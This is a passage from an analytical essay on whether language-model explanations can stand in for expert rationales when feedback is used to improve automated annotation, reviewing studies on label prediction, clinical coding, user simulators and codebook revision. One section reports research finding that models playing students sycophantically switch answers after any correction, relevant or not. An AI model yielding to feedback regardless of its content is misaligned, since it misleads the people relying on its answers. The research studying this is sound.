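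The classifiers did better with either kind of explanation than with none. Model explanations helped more than human ones on HealthFC, but much less on e-SNLI. There, human explanations raised average accuracy by 29 points over no explanation, while GPT-4o mini's best explanations raised it by 19 and Gemma 2's by fewer than 9.

The e-SNLI gap probably reflects label leakage more than reasoning. Dhaini and colleagues told the models not to reveal or hint at the label, but the human explanations usually reveal it, as Hase and colleagues found for this task. A classifier can predict a contradiction from "the boys can't be asleep if they are running" almost without the sentence pair. A fair comparison would require human and model explanations to follow the same rule about revealing the label.

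### Recovering how annotators disagree

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, came closer to changing only the explanations, because they paired the human and model explanations with the same labels. They used natural language inference, the task in SNLI, where people often have good reasons to disagree about which of the three labels applies. For 341 sentence pairs, one earlier project had collected labels from 100 crowd workers per pair, and another had collected labels and explanations from four experts. They tested whether a language model could use the four experts' answers to predict how the 100 crowd workers had split.

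The model read the pair, followed by comments that each gave an explanation and ended with "so I choose" and a label, such as "entailment". It then assigned a probability to each of the three labels. In one condition the experts had written the explanations, and in another the same model had written them for the experts' labels.

One measure of error is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities P and the crowd's shares Q:

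distance = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over the three labels. If the crowd splits 60/30/10 and the model predicts 50/40/10, the distance is 0.10. Lower is better.

| What the model read | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence pair only | 0.284 | 0.289 | 0.324 |
| Experts' labels with experts' explanations | 0.269 | 0.223 | 0.257 |
| Experts' labels with model explanations | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.255 |
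| One model explanation for each possible label | 0.310 | 0.275 | 0.343 |
| Experts' labels with explanations of other pairs | 0.296 | – | – |

Human and model explanations give almost the same results for all three models. The last row makes this result more informative than iPOE's. There, Chen and colleagues gave Llama explanations that a model had written for other sentence pairs with the same label, so the comments had the right labels but reasons that did not fit. Llama's predictions were worse than with no comments. Llama was therefore responding to the content of the explanations, and it found the model's about as useful as the experts'.

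Llama's predictions with the two kinds of explanation were also similar item by item, which matters because equal averages can hide large differences on single items. Its predictions with model explanations differed from those with human explanations by only 0.027 on average, compared with 0.088 for its predictions without any explanations. This is good evidence that the two kinds of explanation had an equal effect on this task, but not that their content agreed, because they differed moderately in words, grammar and meaning.

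The result depends on having the experts' labels. When the model had to explain all three labels without knowing which ones people had chosen, Llama's and Mixtral's predictions were worse than with the sentence pair alone, and only GPT-4o's improved. There is also less benefit for model explanations to reproduce than the close scores suggest. The experts' explanations and labels together brought Llama only 0.015 closer to the crowd. GPT-4o and Mixtral improved much more, but they were not tested with the mismatched explanations, so the labels in the comments could account for much of their gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that Mixtral fails to pick up from explanations how people disagree, yet human and model explanations still score equally when Mixtral uses them.

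Screening Llama's explanations for quality did not help either. One annotator checked 1,581 of them and rejected those that misread the sentences or gave no relevant support for a label. When Chen and colleagues replaced human explanations with the rejected ones, the distance was 0.271 to 0.273, compared with 0.274 for the approved ones. They suggest that the rejected explanations helped because they were more varied. Another possible reason is that an explanation has to be about the right sentences, but its soundness makes little further difference to Llama's output.

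#### Reasons written before the answer

These model explanations were post hoc, which some of the same researchers later saw as a weakness, partly because the model never compares the options. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead took the reasons from chains of thought that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote before answering. In these, the models often compare the options. For example, one considers whether a person who passes a test on the second attempt would feel relieved, accomplished or proud.

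A language model extracts the statements for and against each option from the chain of thought. Because these extracts can distort the original, a program replaces each one with the closest matching clause from it. A smaller model reads these clauses and ranks the options. Kendall's tau measures how well its ranking agrees with the human one. The table gives tau for the supporting statements only, which worked best.

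| Explanations | Language inference | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Human | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| From DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| From QwQ-32B's reasoning | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, a dataset about everyday social situations, using the human explanations gave worse results than using none. But the explanations were few and vague, and came from raters commenting on items they found hard to judge. Outperforming them is therefore weak evidence about how models compare with people who set out to explain a label.

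The large human lead on language inference in 2025 also calls for caution, because knowing how the experts voted could explain most of it, and their reasons may have added little. The human explanations came with the experts' labels, so if three of four explanations support entailment, the smaller model can work out the likely ranking by counting. The reasoning models had no human labels. In the 2024 experiment, where human and model explanations came with the same labels, the human explanations had no advantage.

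Statements against an option were also less useful than statements for one, and using them alone made the rankings worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that models are vague when they reject an answer. This could be a problem for simulated feedback, because a reviewer who corrects a label usually has to explain why the old one was wrong.

### A model and a student review the same charts

Unlike these experiments, *How can a human-in-the-loop feedback mechanism improve the accuracy and reliability* (Meijer, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, includes a reviewer who reads the annotator model's mistakes and comments on them. The annotator model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read hospital discharge summaries from an American intensive-care database and named the main diagnosis. The gold label was the diagnosis the hospital listed first on its bill. A reviewer checked 50 summaries,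 explained each error and assigned it to one of six types. Another model turned the comments into prompt changes, a person approved them, and the next round used 50 new summaries.

Meijer ran three rounds with a model as the reviewer, which saw the summary, the answer and the gold label. He then repeated the three rounds on the same charts with himself as the reviewer. He was a computer science student with no clinical training, so the experiment compares a model with a careful layperson.

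#### Agreement on the verdict

The two reviewers mostly agreed on which answers were wrong. On a separate set of 100 charts, they gave the same verdict on 92. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 56%, so Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.92 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.82

The agreement is high, though the task was mostly to decide whether two diagnoses mean the same thing. This supports using the model to count errors but doesn't establish that its comments resemble a person's. Meijer did not validate the error types the model assigned.

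#### What the comments contained

His own comments averaged about 305 characters and the model's 99. The gap partly reflects their instructions, because his protocol called for two to four sentences that cited evidence from the chart and suggested what the prompt should learn, while the model was only asked for a comment. With the same protocol, the model could presumably have written 300 characters too. Pan and colleagues' programming experiments showed how much the form of feedback can change the results, and this comparison changed both the form and the reviewer.

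The reviewers also differed in how often they doubted the gold label. Meijer marked 7, 7 and 1 charts in the three rounds as ambiguous, meaning that the label was wrong, vague or a product of billing rules. The model used this category for at most three of the 150 charts, judging by its counts for the other error types. That fits the earlier evidence that models seldom object to a label, but the model's prompt allowed the category only when a case was "genuinely impossible to judge", for example because the note was corrupted or the gold title too vague. A label that was clear but wrong did not qualify. The system left ambiguous cases out of its prompt changes, so doubtful labels that the model did not mark as ambiguous could still shape the prompt.

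Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best example of what the longer comments added. In one chart, the annotator model answered "cholangitis", an infection of the bile duct, but the gold label was septicemia. Meijer commented that the model had named the local infection and missed the body-wide condition it had caused. The new prompt then included an instruction not to return "a contributing cause of the principal diagnosis". In the next round, the model answered "Sepsis due to RLL pneumonia and UTI" for another patient whose gold label was septicemia. Under the old prompt, it might have named only the pneumonia.

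After its first round, the model's comments led to a more general rule, which was to scan the whole text for confirmed diagnoses before choosing one. The sepsis rule looks more useful because it addresses a particular confusion, but it is a single example that the reviewer picked from his own run. Rerunning the second chart with the old prompt would show whether the rule made the difference.

#### Both accuracy paths

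An answer is right under strict accuracy only if it matches the first diagnosis on the bill, and under lenient accuracy if it matches any diagnosis on the bill. A typical bill had 11 diagnoses.

| Round | Strict, model reviewer | Strict, student reviewer | Lenient, model reviewer | Lenient, student reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
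| 3 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Strict accuracy rose by 16 points with the student's comments and by 8 with the model's, but these gains are not directly comparable because the student and the model each graded their own run. In round 1, both runs used the same prompt and charts, and no feedback had been applied yet, so the six-point gap in that round must come mainly from one reviewer marking more strictly.

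Nearly all of the rise in the student's column comes from the third batch having fewer doubtful labels. He marked 19, 18 and 11 answers wrong in the three rounds. These counts include the ambiguous charts, because only answers marked wrong received an error type. Without those charts, 12, 11 and 10 errors remain. Meijer treats the rise as unconfirmed because the third batch may have been easier.

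The same automatic check scored lenient accuracy for both runs. Final accuracy was 0.90 (45 of 50 charts) after the model's comments and 0.86 (43 of 50) after the student's. The runs had already differed by one chart in round 1, when their prompts were identical. A two-chart gap after two rounds of feedback is no reason to prefer the model's comments, but it also doesn't show that the two kinds of comment are equally good.

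### What "no difference" can mean

Suppose, as a simplification, that a system's score rises in proportion to the quality q of the explanations it receives, and that s is how strongly it responds to them. The gap between human and model explanations is then

gap = s · (q_human − q_model)

The gap is zero if the explanations are equally good or if the system ignores them (s = 0). A swap experiment measures only the gap, so a researcher has to check separately whether s is above zero to interpret a null result. The usual way is to feed the system clearly bad explanations and see whether the score falls.

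Llama passed that test on the sentence pairs. Its distance from the crowd was 0.296 with mismatched explanations, 0.269 with human explanations and 0.266 with model explanations. The gap between human and model explanations is about a tenth of the gap between human and mismatched ones, so the null result cannot be due to Llama ignoring the explanations' content. iPOE and the Delft thesis have no run with mismatched explanations.

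A system that passes the test with gross errors may still fail it with subtle ones. Llama did worse with explanations of the wrong sentences, but did just as well with explanations a reader had rejected as with ones the reader had approved. An expert's rationale and a plausible substitute usually differ in subtle ways. For the dishes item, an explanation of a boring lecture would be a weak test of sensitivity. A better test would use an explanation that is about the chore but draws the line between boredom and "no emotion" in the wrong place.

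Feedback can also help a system without fitting the specific case. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a language model write programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. When a program failed, a lookup table supplied short instructions for that type of failure, such as to grasp the object before lifting it, and the model tried again up to five times. It recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures with these instructions and from 68.3% when it just tried again. With instructions for a different type of failure on the same task, it recovered from 86.1%, and one fixed set of instructions for each task did equally well.

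The feedback clearly helped, but diagnosing the particular failure added no measurable benefit. The model did respond to the instructions. On another task, placing a nut, the researchers told it to grasp the centre of an object that it had to hold by the rim, and it recovered less often (82.5%) than with no feedback (97.5%). General advice about lifting and stacking was apparently enough. If a model's diagnoses replaced an expert's in this system, the scores would probably stay the same even if the model misdiagnosed most failures. The same could happen in annotation if most of the gain comes from general advice, such as not to choose a label because of one word.

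Swapping human and model explanations also produces a null result when the model receiving them hardly needs them. Aphale and Singh's larger model recovered from 52 of 55 stacking failures both with and without feedback, so comparing any two harmless sources of feedback on those items would have shown no difference.

Finally, the experiment may be too small to detect a real difference. Aphale and Singh found a difference of −0.8 points between matched and mismatched instructions (95% confidence interval −6.3 to +4.8). They point out that this does not establish equivalence, since matched instructions could still be almost five points better. Their experiment used 252 failures, while each round of the Delft thesis used 50 charts and the HealthFC test used 75 claims. Neither of these two smaller experiments can show a team whether using a model's explanations would keep its loss within one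 or two points.

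## What real reviewers do that simulated ones miss

Most swap experiments fix in advance which items get an explanation and roughly how long each explanation is. A real reviewer decides both for each item. Suppose the annotator model has labelled the dishes item "no emotion". The table compares what a person could do next with what a simulator does when it has the gold label and an ordinary prompt.

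| Decision | A person | A simulator with the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to intervene | May overlook the mistake or think it too small to mention | Comments whenever the two labels differ |
| Which error to raise | Often the one that keeps coming back | Every mismatch, one item at a time |
| How much to say | Anything from "no" to a paragraph | Whatever the prompt asks for |
| Whether to dispute the gold label | Can object, or put the item aside | Nearly always defends it |
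| When to stay silent | When the label is right, but also when unsure or in a hurry | Only when the labels match |

### When people speak up

The best measurements of timing come from research on AI assistants. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a user's corrections of an AI agent into lasting rules, such as deleting temporary files before finishing. They tested it with simulated users and checked the simulation against 790 recorded moments from five AI researchers. The researchers had corrected the AI in 357 of these moments and had not in the other 433, which were comparable.

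The simulator commented at 95.3% of the moments when the researcher did, and stayed silent at 94.0% of the others. Its F1 score for deciding when to correct was 0.906, but nearly half of the sample consists of corrections, which inflates this score. Suppose a reviewer corrects 100 answers out of 1,000. At the same rates, the simulator would comment on 95 of those. It would also comment on 54 answers that the reviewer let pass, and these would make up more than a third of its comments.

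Other simulators match people's timing less well. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) replayed 4,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They had a model write the user's next message at each turn, then checked whether it criticised the assistant where the real user had. Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to act like a real user, criticised at 65% of the moments when the user had, and at no others. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B matched 42% of the real criticisms. Qwen2.5-14B matched 73%, but 62% of its criticisms came when the real user had not complained. Gemini's lack of false positives deserves some suspicion, because they also used Gemini to label which real and simulated messages counted as criticism.

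A simulator with the gold label avoids these mistakes by comparing two labels, but this makes the absence of a correction more informative than it is with a person. In the ChatGPT conversations, about 14% of users' follow-up messages contained criticism and 1% contained praise. The other 85% contained neither, and Naous and colleagues note that a user who sees a flaw may just rephrase the request. A reviewer who leaves a label alone may have approved it, missed the error or run out of time. A system that stores every uncorrected label as a confirmed example would therefore do well with the simulator but accumulate errors with real users.

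### The right moment with the wrong reason

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the simulated correction expressed the preference that human annotators had identified behind the real one, and it did in only 66.8% of cases. In more than a quarter of cases, the simulator produced a correction at the right moment but about something else.

For rationales, this lower figure matters more. In annotation, the simulator uses the gold label to decide when to intervene, so its timing is perfect by construction, but the label doesn't include the reviewer's reason for objecting. A wrong reason may not harm a system that only needs to fix the current item, but a system that turns the reason into a rule will apply the wrong rule to later items. For instance, the two explanations of the dishes item support the same label but produce rules that would treat other chores differently.

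The two-thirds figure is not an estimate for annotation, since preferences about an agent's working habits differ from reasons for a label. An annotation simulator may well do worse, because a simulated expert often has just one item, its label and a codebook, while the procedure Zhou and colleagues tested uses a profile of the user's preferences and the interaction history.

Their main experiments could not reveal this problem. They used three invented users with written profiles, and each user's profile both guided the corrections and determined what counted as a violation. On one set of tasks, 99.8% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers violated a preference without memory, compared with 34.7% after learning with TellOnce. This is good evidence that the system learns from a consistent user whose reasons someone has written down. It is weaker evidence that the system learns from the five researchers,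 whose reasons the simulator missed a third of the time.

### How much a reviewer says

Real users often don't say enough to make clear what they want. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts users' negative feedback into four kinds: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, and asking for clarification. Users tell the model what to change only when they include a correction.

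One experiment tested how much the detail in a reviewer's comment matters. Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and wrote three comments on each error. Qwen3-8B then revised the faulty answers. It fixed 49.2% of the errors with no comment, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, 65.9% when told what was wrong, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. A simulator that always explains the fix would therefore overstate what a system gains from a reviewer who usually writes "no, not that".

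People also refer to earlier mistakes. One correction that Zhou and colleagues paraphrase from real logs is "You left debug files again." The word "again" marks the mistake as a habit worth a rule. A simulator that sees one item at a time gives a one-off slip the same weight as a mistake it has already explained twenty times. People also limit how far a comment reaches. "Be detailed this time" changes one answer, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes the rule. A reviewer of annotations might mean a remark to cover only one source or one batch, but a simulator's comments have no such limit unless its designer specifies one.

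### Three hours of expert reasons

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, by He and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on what experts add to a codebook. Two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates in the learning sciences labelled what tutors do in online lessons, such as giving a hint or praising a pupil's effort. Their codebook had 29 labels, plus "None". Over six months they labelled utterances separately, met weekly to settle disagreements, and revised the rules. Each estimates spending about 300 hours on the project.

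He and colleagues went back to the earliest version of this codebook. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. For each utterance, the researchers measured the models' disagreement as

D = −Σ p · log₂ p / log₂ 6

where p is the share of the six models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. D is 0 if all six agree, about 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if each chooses a different label.

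The researchers then tried three ways of using the experts' time on the labels and utterances the models disagreed on. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed new codebook entries and the experts edited them. In another, the experts answered the model's questions about the rules. In the third, each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances and wrote a reason for every label, without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol used these 120 labels and reasons to rewrite 24 of the 30 entries.

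The six models then applied each codebook to 4,032 other utterances that the experts had labelled. The accuracy figures are averages over eight ways of combining the models' answers.

| Codebook | Expert time (each) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited 12 of the model's entries, other entries unrevised | 0.9 hours | 52.0% |
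| Experts edited 12 of the model's entries, other entries revised by the model | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Revised from experts' answers alone | 3.0 hours | 56.2% |
| Revised from experts' answers and a diagnosis of unclear rules, best version | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Revised from experts' labels and reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

Accuracy did not improve when GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook alone, even though it had read the disputed utterances and all six models' labels and explanations. He and colleagues suggest that on a borderline case a model can only guess which side the experts would take. On the labels that divided the models most, the F1 score was 0.295 with the earliest codebook, 0.323 after the model's solo revision and 0.568 with the experts' labels and reasons.

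A preliminary study by He and colleagues provides similar evidence. They adapted two automatic prompt-optimisation methods to revise the codebook, using labels the models agreed on in place of expert labels. On 586 utterances, the revised codebooks scored 48.7% and 51.2%, compared with 55.0% for the unrevised one.

#### Labels or reasons

None of these results shows whether the experts' labels or their reasons produced the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to take rules only from the reasons. But the labels determined which codebook entry each utterance went to, and the model could quote disputed utterances in that entry as examples. It could also have worked out a rule from an utterance and its label, despite these instructions.

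The substitution itself remains untested. A direct test would build a codebook using the experts' 120 labels and reasons written by a model. If that codebook also reached about 65% accuracy, a project could ask its experts for labels alone. The question-and-answer results give some reason to expect that the experts' words matter too. Their answers contained general rules and no labels for particular utterances, yet those answers alone raised accuracy by 2.8 points, even though the model could revise only 12 entries.

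The rewritten codebook's 7.1-point lead over the six-month codebook also needs careful interpretation. The experts gave their three hours of feedback after finishing the six months of work, during which they had labelled the same utterances used in the test. The revision process did not use those labels, but the experts' reasons came from people with about 300 hours of practice. The rewritten codebook also benefited from being written by a language model for language models to read. Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the experts' final version in the same style would show how much of the lead comes from presentation.

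The result is still a strong argument for collecting short reasons on disputed items when a project's experts already know the material well. The reasons averaged 22 words for one expert and 33 for the other. Writing them also changed the experts' thinking. One reported that their understanding of the labels grew during the task and that "the quality of my responses changed as I worked". A simulated expert with a fixed prompt and no memory cannot develop in this way as it works through the items.

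### How experts settle a doubtful label

A simulator is given the gold label, but the tutoring experts had to argue about many of theirs. In the first stage of the project, they initially disagreed on 336 of 825 utterances, or 41%. When they could not agree, they put the case aside and returned to it once the codebook was clearer. They settled on more than one label for 6.1% of the test utterances. A simulator given only the first of these labels would explain why it is right and might argue against another that the experts had also accepted.

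He and colleagues tried to simulate the experts' arguments by giving two copies of GPT-4o one expert's original label each and letting them debate for up to ten rounds. The outcome matched the experts' eventual decision in 52.1% of the 336 cases. Adding a persona drawn from each expert's doctoral thesis lowered this to 47.6%. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would do about as well.

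The personas also disagreed with each other less than the real experts did. When GPT-4o labelled the 825 utterances once as each expert, the two sets of labels differed on 110, a third as many as the experts' own labels. Each set matched the experts' final label about 41% of the time, so the two personas often agreed on a wrong label. Changing the persona altered the labels less than changing the model did. A team that simulates a panel of reviewers with one model and several personas will therefore probably see too much agreement and conclude that its codebook is clearer than it is.

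A newer model might debate better than GPT-4o, but the experts' discussions also led to a rule change, which the simulation did not. A reviewer who objects to a gold label, as the student in the Delft thesis did on some charts, can expose a fault in the codebook that a simulator defending every label would leave in place.

### Whether real feedback tells a model something new

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested feedback from real conversations. They had Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B revise 1,000 answers that users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision addressed the complaint. Seeing it raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

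The feedback clearly contained something the models had not worked out for themselves, but Gemini 3 Flash usually fixed the problem the user had in mind without being told about it. The 19-point gap is also uncertain, because a person who checked a sample of the verdicts on real conversations agreed only slightly with the judge (kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much higher on the planted errors (0.81), where the feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%.

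On the planted errors, however, Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the feedback and the revisions. Its feedback could improve its own revisions because it had the correct answer when it wrote the feedback. This supports using simulated experts, since a gold label gives a model the same kind of advantage. It is still unclear whether a model with the correct answer could also have written the real users' complaints.

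A model surely could not anticipate some of the complaints that real reviewers make. Before their test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that applied only to the person who gave it, such as a request for a vegan version from someone who had asked for a pasta recipe. This was more than half of the negative feedback. Annotation projects have similar private conventions. A clinical team may decide to code tiredness as a symptom only when the patient complains of it. No model can infer that rule from general knowledge or a single gold label, though it might infer it from several labels.

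Don-Yehiya and colleagues go further and speculate that real feedback contains information missing from the models' weights, because model judges often fail to recognise its value. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better revision in cases where only the one made with feedback had solved the problem. On real conversations, it chose the successful revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Some of these apparent errors may come from the unreliable verdicts on what counted as solved. But on the planted errors, where those verdicts were sound, the judge still chose the larger model's successful revision only 54.6% of the time.

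That shows a gap in these models more than a limit on what any model could know. It still affects comparisons between human and simulated feedback, because a model judging the results may give no credit for corrections that only a person supplied, which would make the two kinds of feedback look more alike than they are.

### Simulated students who give in to any correction

A reviewer's feedback often starts an exchange, and a simulated person has to hold a position during it and change that position for the right reasons. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this with models playing pupils who had made a mistake in mathematics. For example, a pupil works out 182 − 125 as 63 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The teacher then addresses that misconception, addresses a different one, or says only that the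 answer is wrong.

A pupil who really held the misconception should change their answer mainly after the relevant reply. Do and colleagues measure this with a selective flip score:

score = F_relevant − ½ · (F_irrelevant + F_generic)

Each F is the share of cases in which the simulated pupil switches to the correct answer. A score of 1 means the pupil switches only after relevant feedback, and a score near 0 means the content of the feedback makes no difference.

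Across seven models, two datasets and two prompts, the scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.14. On one dataset, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the right answer after 96% of relevant replies, 94% of irrelevant ones and 93% of generic ones. The weaker Llama 3.1 8B switched after 73%, 68% and 59%. Models that solved the problems better were less selective. Having the model first explain its wrong answer did not help, even though the stronger models gave explanations that fitted the misconception well. When the teacher objected, they apparently solved the problem again from scratch.

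The prompts gave the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made the role harder to maintain. Do and colleagues also compare the models with an ideal pupil, and real children may be less selective. A child who is told only that 63 is wrong might check the calculation and notice a slip, but a child who did not know how to borrow would not get it right 93% of the time.

Unlike a simulated pupil, a simulated expert is supposed to know the answer, but its stated reason may be as shallow as the pupil's misconception. If the annotator model replied with a poor counterargument, the simulated expert might abandon its reason but keep the gold label, because the label is in the prompt. A system such as ARIA, which asks its experts questions, would then store the last reason the simulator gave.

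### Making simulators more realistic

Training changes this behaviour far more than prompting does. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write examples of selective pupils, who accept relevant corrections and question or ignore the others. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on these examples raised its score by 0.555 on one dataset and 0.250 on the other. For Llama 3.1 8B the gains were 0.447 and 0.090, so the gain depended on the model and on how finely the dataset distinguished misconceptions. Much of the improvement carried over when they trained on one dataset and tested on the other. A model wrote the examples to match the researchers' idea of a good pupil, so the gains show that training can produce selective behaviour, but not that the trained models behave like children.

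Naous and colleagues instead trained on real behaviour, fine-tuning Gemma models on about 130,000 conversations to write the user's next message. In a second version, the model wrote a private evaluation of the assistant's answer before writing the message. Each evaluation contained a thought, a rating and a reaction, and Gemini had inferred the ones used for training from the conversations. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

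| Measure | Prompted to act as a user | Trained on users' messages | Trained on messages and evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of criticism (F1, out of 100) | 57.3 | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Similarity to human writing (1 is a perfect match) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with real users' ratings | 0.24 | – | 0.38 |
| Score of an assistant trained with the simulator | 39.8% | 40.6% | 41.1% |

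Training made the simulator write more like a person and improved its timing. Adding the evaluations made it slightly less likely to criticise, which lowered the timing score, but brought its ratings closer to those of real users. This comparison used a separate set of 909 conversations that people had rated themselves, so the improvement does not depend on Gemini's scoring. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the advantage over prompting shrank to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant.

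The last row shows how much the added realism helped when training an assistant. Naous and colleagues trained a small assistant in conversation with each simulator, using rewards from a separate model. A Gemini judge then scored the assistant against checklists of what each task required. The assistant scored 28.8% before training, so even the crude simulator provided most of the benefit. The more realistic ones added about a point, roughly the size of the variation between runs. The checklists may not capture what an assistant learns from realistic users, such as how to respond to a vague complaint.

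To apply this approach to annotation, a project would need records of real reviewing sessions, including the labels that reviewers left alone and the ones they disputed. A project without expert rationales is unlikely to have such records. It could borrow them from another project, much as Yan and colleagues used people's corrections of one parser to simulate corrections of another. But a simulator trained on the tutoring experts would learn when those two people object and how they phrase it, and a hospital's coders may do both differently.

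## What a gain under simulated feedback shows about a method

An annotation system can score well with a simulated reviewer that behaves quite unlike a real one. Suppose a system improves from 70% accuracy to 80% when a language model plays the reviewer. A team that concludes from this that the system will help experts improve their annotation is assuming that the rationales caused the improvement, rather than the correct labels that came with them. It is also assuming that experts' rationales would work as well as the model's, that experts would write them as often and as fully, and that the extra accuracy would be worth their time.

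### Splitting the gain with five conditions

Call the improvement the team measured the simulated gain, and the improvement it would see with experts the real gain:

simulated gain = accuracy with model rationales − accuracy without feedback

real gain = accuracy with expert rationales − accuracy without feedback

Both include whatever the correct labels contribute alone. To isolate that contribution, the team can run the same system on the same items under five conditions. The accuracies in this table are invented.

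| Condition | What the system receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | The original codebook | 70% |
| Labels only | The correct labels for the reviewed items | 77% |
| Labels with mismatched rationales | The same labels, each with a model's rationale for a different item | 77% |
| Labels with model rationales | The same labels, each with a model's rationale for that item | 80% |
| Labels with expert rationales | The same labels, each with an expert's rationale for that item | 79% |

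The simulated gain is 10 points, but the model's reasons supply only 3 of them:

simulated gain = (77 − 70) + (77 − 77) + (80 − 77) = 7 + 0 + 3

The real gain is 9 points, close to the headline figure. But the experts' reasons add only 2 points to what the labels achieve alone, while the model's reasons added 3, so the simulation overstated the value of having experts write reasons by half. A team that saw only the final scores, 80 with the model's reasons and 79 with the experts', would probably call the two kinds of reasons equivalent and miss that difference. A project short of expert time might reasonably collect only labels.

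Mismatched rationales can do harm, as they did when Llama predicted how crowd workers would split. If they had lowered accuracy to 74% here, the model's rationales would beat them by six points, which would show that the system responds to what the rationales say. But the project would gain only three points by using the model's rationales instead of labels alone.

A team with gold labels and no expert rationales can run the first four conditions, which is enough to detect when most of a gain comes from the labels. Only the last condition measures the real gain, and it is idealised because experts explain every reviewed item with the correct label already settled. Real reviewers are less thorough and more selective, which could raise or lower the gain.

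### When two methods change places

A team choosing between methods may not care about the exact size of the gain, but it still needs the right method to score higher in the simulation. A second invented example shows how this can fail. Both methods start from 70%.

| | With model rationales | With expert rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 75% |
| Method B | 78% | 79% |

Both methods help in simulation and with experts, but A scores two points higher than B in simulation and four points lower with experts. This could happen if A turns each rationale directly into a codebook rule, which is easier with a model's sentences than with an expert comment like "Ugh", while B first collects several comments on the same kind of mistake.

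Comparisons with real people suggest that simulations usually rank training methods in roughly the right order. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used language models in place of people to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, and compared several ways of training a chatbot on such judgements. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Two pairs changed places. In one of them, people slightly preferred a model trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to ChatGPT (win rates of 55.1% and 52.9%), but the simulated judges preferred ChatGPT (61.4% to 46.8%). *AlpacaFarm* does not treat this as a major mistake, since nobody expected a small model to beat ChatGPT by much. However, the simulation was built to assess methods like PPO, and it was wrong by a wide margin about how the PPO model compared with ChatGPT, an outside system.

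In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with 530 people and with a simulated twin of each. Participants compared four chatbots: an ordinary one, one that received a description of the user, one trained on many people's preferences, and one trained to adapt to the individual. GPT-4o simulated each twin from the participant's profile. When the twins held their own conversations, they ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the people did. When they read the participants' conversations instead, they swapped the top two. People barely separated those two, so the swap is not a serious failure, but researchers most need a test when methods perform similarly.

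The twins were much worse at predicting individuals. When GPT-4o read a participant's own conversations, it named that person's favourite chatbot 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. In the twins' conversations, GPT-4o ranked the chatbot listed first as best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last as best in 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias mostly cancelled out in the overall ranking. The same bias could have decided the winner in a test that always listed one method first.

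Agreement between simulators is not much of a safeguard either. *EIBench* (2026) tests how well chatbots handle emotional conversations, using two simulators from different companies. Their rankings correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70. People gave the top two places to chatbots that both simulators had ranked in the middle, and seemed to care more about how a chatbot positioned itself in the conversation.

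### Whether simulation sets an upper or a lower limit

The gain under simulated feedback need not be an upper or lower bound on the gain with expert feedback. In the invented example, Method B does better with experts than in simulation, and Method A does worse. Researchers without expert feedback therefore cannot assume an upper bound because a simulated reviewer never errs and real reviewers can only do worse, or a lower bound because experts know more than a model.

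#### The reviewer who never errs

A simulated reviewer that sees the gold label can still give the wrong reason for it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4.1 mini the correct answers and had it comment on other models' wrong ones. They then examined the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong after up to ten attempts. Poor feedback explained 25 to 31% of these failures on two datasets that supply only the final answer, and 0 to 14% on two that also supply a worked solution. The datasets differ in other ways too, but a gold label without an expert's reason is much more like a final answer alone than like a worked solution.

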